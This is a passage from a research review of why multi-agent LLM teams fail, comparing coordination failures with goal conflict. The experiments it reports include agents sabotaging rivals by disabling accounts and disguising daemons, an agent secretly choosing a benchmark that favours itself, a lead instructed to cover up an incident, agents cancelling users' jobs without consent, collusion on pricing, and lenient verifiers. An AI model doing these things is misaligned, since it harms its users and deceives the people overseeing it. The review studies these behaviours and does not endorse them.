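Neither definition distinguishes an agent that made a mistake from one that pursued its own objective, because replacing a bad action with a good one works equally well in both cases. Conflict can also undo a correction. In the version of the bus-lane example where the critic rejects anything open to doubt, an investigator could change the writer's 7 million back to 12 million. The critic would reject the report again, and the writer would probably lower the figure again. The writer's step would therefore not count as the cause of the error under the test, although the writer put the wrong figure in the report.

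*ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents per run, each with its own steps and failure modes. This is better suited to studying conflict, which requires at least two components. But a failure mode such as "withheld information" describes only what an agent did, not why.

### When execution departs from the plan

A run can fail because the planner chooses subgoals that don't serve the task or because the executor fails at good ones. Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, studied these roles in systems built on small language models. Their planner chooses a subgoal, and their executor carries it out action by action. With Llama-3.1 8B, the system succeeded 58% of the time on familiar kinds of household task in the text simulation ALFWorld, compared with 12% for an older planner–executor system that used the same model but relied only on prompts.

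The best evidence about the source of the failures comes from a later stage of training, on science tasks in another simulation, ScienceWorld. Park and Kwon kept the planner fixed and trained the executor further by trial and error. Success rates rose, especially on unfamiliar tasks, so some of the earlier failures must have come from execution or from the executor's inability to cope with imperfect subgoals. The experiment doesn't show how many came from the planner.

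Park and Kwon use the term "objective drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its intended goal, which they attribute largely to small execution errors that add up. In their examples from other systems, agents went round in loops or repeated commands that the simulation had already rejected. These failures look like error, and nothing in them suggests a competing goal.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often agents follow their plans. They had a model write a plan, then gave it to a standard executor that used the same model and chose one action at a time. A program checked whether the executor completed every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. Across three models and four benchmarks, the executor followed the plan in 12% to 68% of runs.

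On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B followed longer plans less reliably. It kept to 92% of the shortest plans, 50% of those with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of those with eight or more. Some decline is inevitable because a single missed step counts as a failure, but Gemma's success rate fell much faster than that of an executor that completes each step 85% of the time, which would finish 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans.

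The executor had the whole plan in its context, but departing from a plan can be sensible. If an agent is following a plan to get a cup from the kitchen and sees one on the way, it should skip the kitchen. The checking program would still count this as a departure, so these rates don't measure disobedience.

Oota and colleagues also built executors that enforce the structure of each kind of plan. These raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The objective stayed the same and only the control program changed, which suggests that the original executor was poorly designed. Following the plan may not account for the whole gain, because the method that did best on ALFWorld tries several plans and keeps the most promising result, which gives it more than one chance at the task.

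### Critics that accept or reject wrongly

Incomplete and incorrect checks together make up 13.5% of the labels in MAST. In one ChatDev run, a chess program passed every round of review even though it allowed illegal moves. The reviewers had looked at the code without testing it against the rules of chess. Frameworks with a dedicated verifier, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, still had fewer failures overall than those without one.

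The 13.5% can't be read as an error rate for critics, because calculating one requires knowing how many correct and incorrect drafts the critics saw and what they decided about each. The figure also leaves out many wrong acceptances, because when a programmer makes a mistake and the verifier misses it, Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to the original mistake.

Wrong rejections are even harder to find. MAST has no separate category for them, and a critic that keeps sending back good drafts would produce a trace full of repeated revisions, which an annotator could reasonably label as repeating a step or failing to recognize that the task is finished. These are two of the most common failure modes in MAST, and the published shares don't show how many of these cases began with an overly strict critic.

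### Records from newer models

The models behind MAST are now old. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the same 14 failure modes to teams built on the newer open models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Better models should make fewer plain errors, so conflict could account for a larger share of the remaining failures even if it became no more common.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over two years, as single agents. They found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, which includes behaving the same way when a task is repeated. Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.16 out of 1. One failed trace from such an agent is weak evidence of a lasting objective,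 since the next run would probably succeed.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) is the largest study of recent models. It analysed more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent represented a different person or organization and had private files, so the study doesn't replicate MAST. But in many scenarios the agents had a common aim, which makes those runs similar to a composite agent's.

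In the legal scenarios, lead agents often reported that documents were unavailable when another agent on their contact list had them. Whether they asked the other agents depended mostly on the wording of the task. They tended to ask only when the task named the documents those agents held. The researchers had in effect run the first step of the two-step test, and the result suggests a coordination failure.

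Some false statements looked like deliberate withholding until the researchers checked the logs. In one run, only one agent could reach the web. Its built-in browsing tool rejected two requests, so the agent told another agent that it had no access, and the team failed. It could have reached the web through a command line but never tried. In another run, an agent with the same access used the command line and found the answer.

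Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated calculations, but a false report such as "no access" could spread through a whole team unchallenged. This is a more basic failure than a critic with the wrong threshold, because no agent checked such claims at all. The study relied heavily on automated labelling and makes no claim about how common each failure is.

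The study also includes conflicts that the researchers planted. In one security incident, an analyst showed the lead agent that it had isolated the wrong computer and identified the right one, but the lead refused to change its decision. Its refusal even after receiving the missing fact fits goal conflict, and here the cause is known because the researchers had privately instructed the lead to cover up what had happened. An investigator who couldn't see that instruction could have mistaken the lead's behaviour for stubbornness or a misunderstanding.

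## Controlled comparisons of agent teams with single agents

If every agent in a team has the same goal and the team still does worse than one agent alone, the most likely cause is poor coordination. Information may not reach the agent that needs it, two agents may do the same work, or communication may take effort away from the task. Several research groups have measured this loss. Their comparisons are fair only if the single agent gets the same tools, information and computation as the team.

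### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. They kept prompts and tools the same and matched computation by allowing each team member fewer steps than the single agent. The table shows average success rates.

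| Benchmark | Single agent | Highest reported team | Lowest reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 35% | 63%, centralized | 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35%, decentralized | 21%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66%, decentralized | 56%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35%, independent | 28%, centralized |
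| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52% | 51%, hybrid | 44%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 35%, hybrid | 17%, independent |

The results ranged from a relative gain of 80.8% on Finance Agent to a relative loss of 70.0% on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%.

The traces suggest why the two extremes differ. A financial question can be split into parts, so separate agents can study regulatory news, company filings and operations. Crafting is a short sequence of steps. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks onto the grid and crafting. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. All three had the same goal, but two of them used the team's budget on unnecessary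 work.

Independent teams did badly partly because their aggregator is designed to join the answers without choosing between them. The comparison also matched computation only loosely. Centralized teams and single agents succeeded about equally often on average (46.3% and 46.6%), but single agents had about three times as much success per token, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Those extra tokens make the teams' gains less impressive and their losses more striking.

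### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success rates. In this model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate on a standardized scale. The benefit reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the model predicts that adding agents will lower the success rate.

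The threshold is a rule of thumb at best. The 0.040 estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45%. Workbench is an exception, since decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents even though single agents succeeded 63% of the time. The −0.236 estimate also became unreliable once the analysis accounted for similarities between results from the same benchmark. However, the threshold correctly predicted the results for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

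Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, describes a simple mechanism that would produce such a threshold. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents are right, the expected change in that share is

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

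Accuracy falls whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is two-thirds. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The second group can get worse even if every agent in it is trying to get the right answer, because so many of its answers are already right that more are lost than corrected.

The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add little to the prediction. The full model is better at ranking, and picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. In a January 2026 post about an earlier version with 180 configurations,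 Kim and colleagues wrote that the 87% applied to "unseen tasks". The claim in the later paper is narrower, because the held-out configurations come from benchmarks that the statistical model had already been fitted to. Success rates on an entirely new benchmark remain hard to predict.

### What "17 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times, and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures come from the tokens in the traces and estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause during a run, not the ratio of wrong answers.

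The task-level ratio divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so a team could not fail 17 times as many. Independent teams failed 63.0% (a ratio of 1.18), and centralized teams failed 53.7% (1.01). Across the study, Kim and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the trace-level figure had no significant independent effect on success (p = 0.66).

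The study also classified errors by type. Its "coordination failure" category covers misread messages, clashes over who does what, and agents with different versions of the current state. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. The first two rates are low, but the study's definition is narrower than the one used here because it excludes cases where an agent omits a fact another agent established earlier. The study counts those omissions separately. Their rate fell to 8.3% in centralized teams, from a baseline of 16% to 25%, presumably because the orchestrator read every worker's output.

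### When the single agent gets the same computation

Many studies that favour teams give the single agent only one attempt. A debate among five agents over two rounds needs about ten model calls, so the single agent should also get several attempts at the same question. The usual method is to take a majority vote over its answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies for this problem. Teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons for which the study also reported a baseline with several attempts. In 53 of those comparisons, the team's advantage disappeared against the several-attempt baseline. Across the nine studies, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget.

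In one of the nine studies, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared single attempts with five-agent teams across 14 pairs of model and benchmark. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time. A majority vote over the five agents' first answers, taken before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time, but debate among the agents was right only 71.5% of the time. The gain over a single attempt came from having five answers, and the discussion reduced it.

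Tran and Kiela (2026) found a similar result in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, which tested questions that require linking several facts. Single agents matched or beat teams across three model families when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. Their theory predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of a long context, or when the team is allowed more computation. Both conditions are common in practice. For example, a team of research agents with separate contexts may be worth the extra computation when there are hundreds of documents to read.

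### Two agents, one program

Programming makes coordination harder, because pieces that work separately may not work together. *CooperBench* (2026) gave models two features to add to the same software. For every model tested, one agent building both features succeeded more often than two agents building one each. The gap reached 50% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2. Success also fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

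In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents that split a program between them scored 25 to 39 percentage points lower than one agent that saw everything. The gap was still 25 to 30 points when the specification named the data structures to use.

This result exposes a weakness in the two-step test. The failure persisted after the agents had received much better information, which could suggest goal conflict even though nobody had given them different aims. Each agent still didn't know what code the other was writing at that moment, and no specification written in advance could contain that information. The first step of the test, supplying missing information, therefore has to include access to the other agents' current work as well as fuller instructions.

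*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) comes close to making that change. Two agents each received one requirement, and some pairs of requirements were contradictory. On those pairs, a single agent with both requirements and the tests that defined success passed 98% of the time. Two agents that also had the tests but worked in parallel, unaware of each other, passed 38% of the time. Much of the gap closed, with about the same token use, when the second agent started from the first one's finished code. Both two-agent set-ups had the same goals, so the improvement came from the order of work and access to the other agent's code.

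Heng's experiment with a limit of 20 command runs also included a single agent. That agent, which didn't have to guess how many commands others had run, never exceeded the limit, while ordinary teams issued 57 to 72 commands each.

### What a planner and a verifier are worth

Most frameworks assign roles only through prompts, so a verifier can rewrite the code it is supposed to check. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with operating-system permissions. The planner can read the full requirements but can't touch the code. The executor can edit and run code but sees only a short brief. The verifier can read the requirements, the code and the executor's test logs, but can't edit the code or run tests.

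On 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, the full team scored 0.5 points higher than a single agent with full access, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The planner raised the team's average score by 2.4 points, and the verifier lowered it by 5.5 points.

Heng reanalysed other TeamBench runs, covering six models and 28 tasks, and found that removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points and removing the verifier lowered it by 11 to 12. The two analyses used different tasks, and TeamBench's figures give partial credit while Heng's count only complete passes. The choice of model may also matter. Gemini-3 Flash was the weakest of the three verifiers that TeamBench compared, approving 77% of the failing work it judged, while Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 60% and GPT-5.4 Mini 36%. Heng's figures don't isolate the effect of the roles, because teams with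 more roles also used more computation.

The measured advantage of full teams over single agents on TeamBench depends heavily on a formal sign-off requirement. The default grader fails any run without a valid sign-off file. In a team, the verifier writes this file, but single agents often omitted it. Under that rule, teams passed 35.4% of the tasks in Heng's sample and single agents passed 15.9%. When Heng counted runs that failed only because of the sign-off as passes, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%. This reduced the gap by about three-quarters, and the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

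TeamBench's leaderboard already uses the more lenient rule, but some of its scores for single agents still look too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of tasks with the full requirements and 27.8% with only the brief. Having less information shouldn't help that much, so something other than skill probably lowered the 7.8% score. The full team also passed 27.8%, and its 20-point gain over the single agent with the full requirements is doubtful for the same reason.

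As in the scaling study, teams helped most where single agents struggled. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and 7 to 10 points lower on the three-fifths where it scored highest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. If a single agent scores badly on a task through bad luck, almost any second attempt will look like an improvement, whether by a team or a single agent.

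The traces also suggest how information gets lost. On average, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical details in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The second figure is a lower bound, because an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words.

### Lenient verifiers

TeamBench's verifiers mostly erred by approving bad work, whereas a critic that gives too much weight to avoiding errors should, in theory, reject good work. Among runs with a verdict, the verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the grader and rejected only 6.6% of those that passed. Nearly half of all runs had no valid verdict, and if these count as refusals to approve, the share of failing work approved drops to 22.3%.

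Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it was finished. Careless checking explains both behaviors, though they could be mistaken for collusion, and the verifiers had nothing to gain from approving bad work. Human verifiers did no better in a small pilot with the same permissions. In 11 sessions with three-person teams, the verifier approved the result every time, although the work met only 60% of the checks on average when regraded.

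Kim and colleagues also compared enforced roles with roles assigned only by prompt. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times under prompts alone and 72 times under enforcement, but the pass rates were almost the same, at 42.7% and 40.5%. An agent can often step outside its role without any measurable effect on the task. A role violation in a trace is therefore weak evidence of a harmful conflict, since the agent may have been trying to finish the job.

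### Large swarms

Anthropic tested much larger teams in its study of multi-agent systems. In one experiment, 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The copies shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. The team found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21.

The comparison was uneven because the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm could also search anywhere, while each independent agent was assigned part of the core code. About half of the swarm's findings were outside the core code. Counting only flaws in the core code, the swarm found about 5 per million tokens and the independent agents about 3, which Anthropic describes as comparable. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so each found some that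 the other missed. A fairer test would give independent agents the same 27 million tokens and the same freedom to search.

The search suited a swarm because an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil the other agents' work. Building a computer game was much harder. Anthropic ran swarms of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours each and measured the share of their proposed code changes that was merged into the shared program. That share fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 proposals but merged or closed few of them, often because the changes clashed.

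Only Sonnet 5's agents got most of their changes merged while also working on shared files. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had largely avoided those files. Giving the agents fixed roles, or appointing one of them chief executive with authority to assign work, made little difference. Anthropic did not compare the teams with one agent building a game alone, so the games' poor quality may reflect the models' limited skill at game design more than their teamwork.

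### Copies that make the same choice

Teams of copies also have the weakness that they tend to make the same decisions. Besides the 18 agents that chose the same name for a code branch, Anthropic describes a writing workshop in which several agents independently titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm was free to build anything impressive, over half of its agents chose a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have told each other their plans, but those with similar projects still ran into the same problems.

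Adding agents helps less when they make similar errors. If three agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always make the same error, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Similar behaviour among agents can also overload a shared resource. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This case is less purely about coordination than the others, because a slot used by one agent isn't available to another. Anthropic also found that similar behaviour makes it easier for agents to collude, as in a pricing game.

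### Facts that only one member has

Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment comes closest to isolating the harm from dividing information among agents. Groups often chose the wrong one of two options, such as job candidates, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of every model except Mythos 5 did worse than a coin toss, and each model faced 400 cases, so chance can't explain the result.

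According to Anthropic, human groups fail in the same way. Members either don't mention the facts that only they know, or mention them and then give in once the others seem to agree. Neither failure requires a selfish motive. A member who hears three colleagues favour the same candidate can reasonably doubt their own evidence, unless they realize that all three are relying on the same few facts.

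Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a version with four options on an open-weight model. When the evidence was divided among the agents, groups that debated scored below chance. They also did worse than groups whose messages had been replaced with mismatched content, which suggests that the discussion itself pushed agents towards the wrong answer.

### How much is left for goal conflict

A single agent has no teammate to conflict with, so its failure rate roughly measures how many failures come from the task's difficulty and the model's limits. Across the six benchmarks in the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average and centralized teams 53.7%, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points.

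Results vary widely between tasks around this average. On PlanCraft, a single agent failed 43 of every 100 tasks and a centralized team failed 72, so the team structure added 29 failures. Unnecessary division of work and smaller budgets for each agent could account for these. In the hidden-profile task, the team structure added nearly all the failures, which came from how the group handled facts that only some members had. Coordination alone can evidently cause losses as large as those in the records of failed runs, so even a severe team failure is very weak evidence about whether the members' goals conflict.

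These experiments do not rule out goal conflict. The agents received the same overall goal, but role prompts and training could still have given them different objectives, as in the exchange game where o3 withheld information despite instructions to cooperate. A team's gains on one part of a task could also hide losses from conflict on another. To measure the effect of conflict, researchers have to vary the agents' goals, as Anthropic did when it told three agents to translate the same program into three different languages.

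## Experiments in which agents receive incompatible goals

Researchers can guarantee that goals conflict by giving agents tasks that can't all succeed. Anthropic told three copies of one model to move the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) to a different language each. Each copy ran in Claude Code on its own virtual machine, and all three could change the backend on a fourth. At the start, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments, and tested each model in 120 four-hour runs.

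### Three agents and one backend

Each agent was only following its own instructions, but all the models soon concluded that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, shutting down rival programs, disabling rival accounts and disguising their own software. The sabotage grew more aggressive as the runs went on. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 agents also fought over shared computing resources in a set-up that nobody had designed as a conflict.

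The models differed in how the fighting ended. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, or were still unsettled after four hours. Some runs ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. In 98% of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce, meaning that all three agreed on a resolution.

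In many of these truces, the agents left notes apologizing for what they had done, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had disguised.

In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. These runs count as truces because of how they ended, so the 98% figure for Mythos 5 doesn't mean that its agents were peaceful throughout. Anthropic concluded that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner.

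The agents were copies of one model, so differences in training can't explain why they fought. Their instructions made the conflict unavoidable, but the sabotage also depended on a mistaken belief about the others' motives. To separate these causes, researchers could tell each agent at the start what the other two had been assigned. If the agents then asked a human which language to use, the sabotage would have resulted from a coordination failure as well as a real goal conflict.

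Migrations can go well when every agent has the same target. According to Anthropic, its employee Mike Krieger used hundreds of agents to turn a Python codebase into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. That project also had eight checkpoints and three rounds of adversarial review, so the shared goal wasn't the only difference from experiments with incompatible goals.

### Whether a truce helps the users

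At most one of the three users could get the language they wanted. If the agents stop and ask a human, no one gets a new backend yet, but the old one can stay in service until someone with the authority to choose decides. That is probably the best result agents with these instructions can achieve.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents' truce included a performance contest between the languages. In one, the Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed the codebase to the Rust agent and gave up on their users' instructions. The Rust agent had expected to win and had looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to be seen looking for a favourable metric.

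The losing users might have had good reasons for their choices that a speed test doesn't measure, such as employing programmers who know only Go. For them, the result was the same as if the Rust agent had locked their agents out, although the contest did less damage and left a record of how the agents had decided. Anthropic's outcome categories describe how each conflict ended, so a high truce rate is weak evidence of how many users would be satisfied.

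### One coordinator or one agent per user

Paliskara and colleagues studied milder conflicts, in which users competed for a limited resource but reasonable compromises were possible. They tested five models on 77 scenarios in four environments. In one arrangement, a single coordinator received every user's request. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message one another directly. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

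The table compares the coordinator with teams that could exchange messages. The first figure in each pair is for Claude Opus 5 and the second for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Environment | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key: researchers share a token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue: programmers share test machines before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
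| Clinic: patients share a full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
| Personal assistant: a group shares an order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

Teams without messages performed very poorly in two environments. They achieved only 7% and 2% of the possible value with the shared token budget, and they rarely honoured the special request in the personal assistant environment. But in the clinic, they did as well as or better than teams with messages for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, teams without messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with messages. Clinic agents without messages could still read shared patient notes, which gave them another way to exchange information.

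These gaps don't directly measure goal conflict, because the coordinator has every user's request in one context, while a team has to pass the same information between agents. The teams' behaviour and the fixes that helped them give a better idea of what went wrong.

### Stalled teams and missing priorities

In one API key scenario, four researchers wanted to run jobs that needed 288 million tokens in total on a budget of 100 million. Someone had to decide which jobs to leave out, but many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol.

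Other agents were too forceful. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and zero for Opus 5 agents. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, possibly because it freed tokens for more valuable work. A group can therefore score well even when an agent acts against a user's wishes.

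Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. Some leads had the only tools for changing jobs, while others could only give advice. Teams with either kind of lead beat leaderless teams at every size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead also beat the coordinator in scenarios with four or eight users. Each researcher still had a separate agent, so the earlier teams seem to have done worse because they had no agent to set priorities.

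The merge queue had a similar problem. Four users each wanted a change in the next software release, but there wasn't time to test them all. When a team merged two changes, it put the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator. Both Claude models reached 97% of the best possible value when the agents knew the release manager's priority order and a lead dropped the lowest-priority change. This test had only five runs per scenario.

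Once Opus 5 agents knew the priority order, they did about as well without the lead as with it. Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last change. Under the two-step test, the Opus 5 result looks like a coordination failure, because supplying a missing fact was enough to fix it. But the priority order was also a decision by someone with authority over all four users, so it may have changed what the agents were trying to achieve.

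### Missing facts and unread messages

The clinic scenarios come closer to separating information from priorities. In them, 17 to 52 agents each represented a caller, and booking an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. The facts about a patient's urgency all arrived in one call in half the scenarios and were spread over two to five calls in the rest.

GPT-5.6-sol teams trailed their coordinator by only 4 percentage points when the facts arrived together, but by 36 points when they were scattered. Most of the 36-point gap must have come from how the teams handled scattered information. Opus 5 teams trailed their coordinator by 12 to 14 points in both conditions. When they failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, some agent still had all the facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases. The agents often booked these patients on a later day to avoid moving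 a routine appointment.

New instructions that told agents not to replace a same-day visit with an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call fixed much of this. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both scored higher than the coordinators, which did not have the new instructions. For Opus 5, other sets of instructions that included the same-day rule worked almost as well, which suggests that its agents failed mainly because they had the wrong priority. These agents all tended to make the same mistake, so there was little sign that they were competing on behalf of their users.

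In the personal assistant environment, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an equal share of a trip. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but the message was in its context in time to act on in only 47% to 67% of runs. Agents honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when they had it in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when they didn't.

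The researchers reran failed team runs with several fixes and with no change. With no change, teams honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5, so many of the original failures were due to chance. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rates to 73.1% and 62.3%.

Agents that read the special request didn't always follow it. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that overrode the request. Agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support, in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. A Claude model identified these unsupported claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones. They also couldn't show that the overrides or unsupported claims caused the poor results. An agent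 that invents a friend's preference may be favouring its own user or just filling a gap in what it knows.

The fixes suggest that many of these losses came from poor coordination, since teams in which each user kept a separate agent matched or beat the coordinator in the clinic, the merge queue and the smaller API key scenarios. A coordinator doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sonnet 5's coordinator achieved only 32% of the possible value in the API key environment, and *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) found that one agent serving several users can also fail to keep its priorities stable.

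### Agreement that serves neither side

Agents with opposed objectives might also give in too easily. In *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) write that such agents collapse into agreement that satisfies neither side. They simulated over 60,000 visits to a financial firm's website, in which one agent tried to persuade a visitor, played by another agent, to contact an adviser.

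The experiment is weak evidence for this claim. It was designed to test a control program that steered the conversation, and the researchers say they saw collapse during development but don't give a rate. The program also limited the range of resistance scores the visitor could report, and the definition of success included a low final score. In their example of a conversation without the program, the visitor became more resistant until the conversation ended with no deal, which is the opposite of collapse.

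Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, provide better evidence of a narrower problem. In the more than 2,500 conversations they ran, mostly between customers and sellers of cars, hotel rooms or supplies, an agent sometimes started to speak or act like the other side. In one, the agent booking a hotel room began putting together a package as if it worked for the hotel.

This happened in 5% to 70% of completed deals, depending on the model, and usually began after about seven turns. Customer agents did it more often than sellers. About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, so the problem didn't show up in the completion rate. Telling agents to represent only their own side didn't eliminate it, but requiring them to state their role in every reply reduced the rate to 9% among the GPT and Claude models tested. The study used 2025 models, and the newest GPT model tested,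 GPT-5, already had rates of only 2% to 10%.

A customer agent that argues for the hotel fails its own user, although the hotel may get a very good result. Some models also switched roles in simulated medical consultations, where the doctor and patient had no competing objectives. Agents can therefore switch roles without having opposed goals, and confusion about roles may explain much of this behavior.

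Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives*, describe a mathematical case in which neither side gets what it wants. Two agents take turns revising the same answer, and each moves it a little towards its own target. If the answer is a single number, the targets are *x* and *y*, and the agents pull with strengths *a* and *b*, the answer settles near

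(*ax* + *by*)/(*a* + *b*)

If two equally strong agents have targets of 0 and 10, the result is 5, and both miss their targets. Both also miss if the agent with the target of 0 is three times as strong, which makes the result 2.5.

This result follows almost directly from the assumption that each agent always moves the latest answer towards a fixed target. It also applies only where halfway answers exist. A compromise on the length of a report may be fine, but if one agent pushes the cost of the bus lanes towards 7 million and another towards 12 million, they could settle on 9.5 million, a figure that no document supports.

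In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available gains. They took about three rounds, while rational bargainers would need 1.25 on average. When delay reduced the gains, the agents kept only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the rational benchmark. In a 2026 study by Shekkizhar and colleagues of agents with private files, 73 of the 175 valid contracts could have been replaced by a deal that helped one side without hurting the other. Agents with opposed goals can evidently reach poor agreements, but there is no good evidence that they generally reach agreements that serve neither side.

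### Incompatible roles under one user

The rate of sabotage among Anthropic's migration agents is a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary scaffold, because those agents had no common supervisor and had enough access to lock one another out. A composite agent has one user who can settle a dispute about the goal, and a scaffold that can limit what each component may change. A planner would have to make an obvious mistake to assign three different programming languages to the same backend, and workers could report the contradiction to the planner before they started sabotaging one another.

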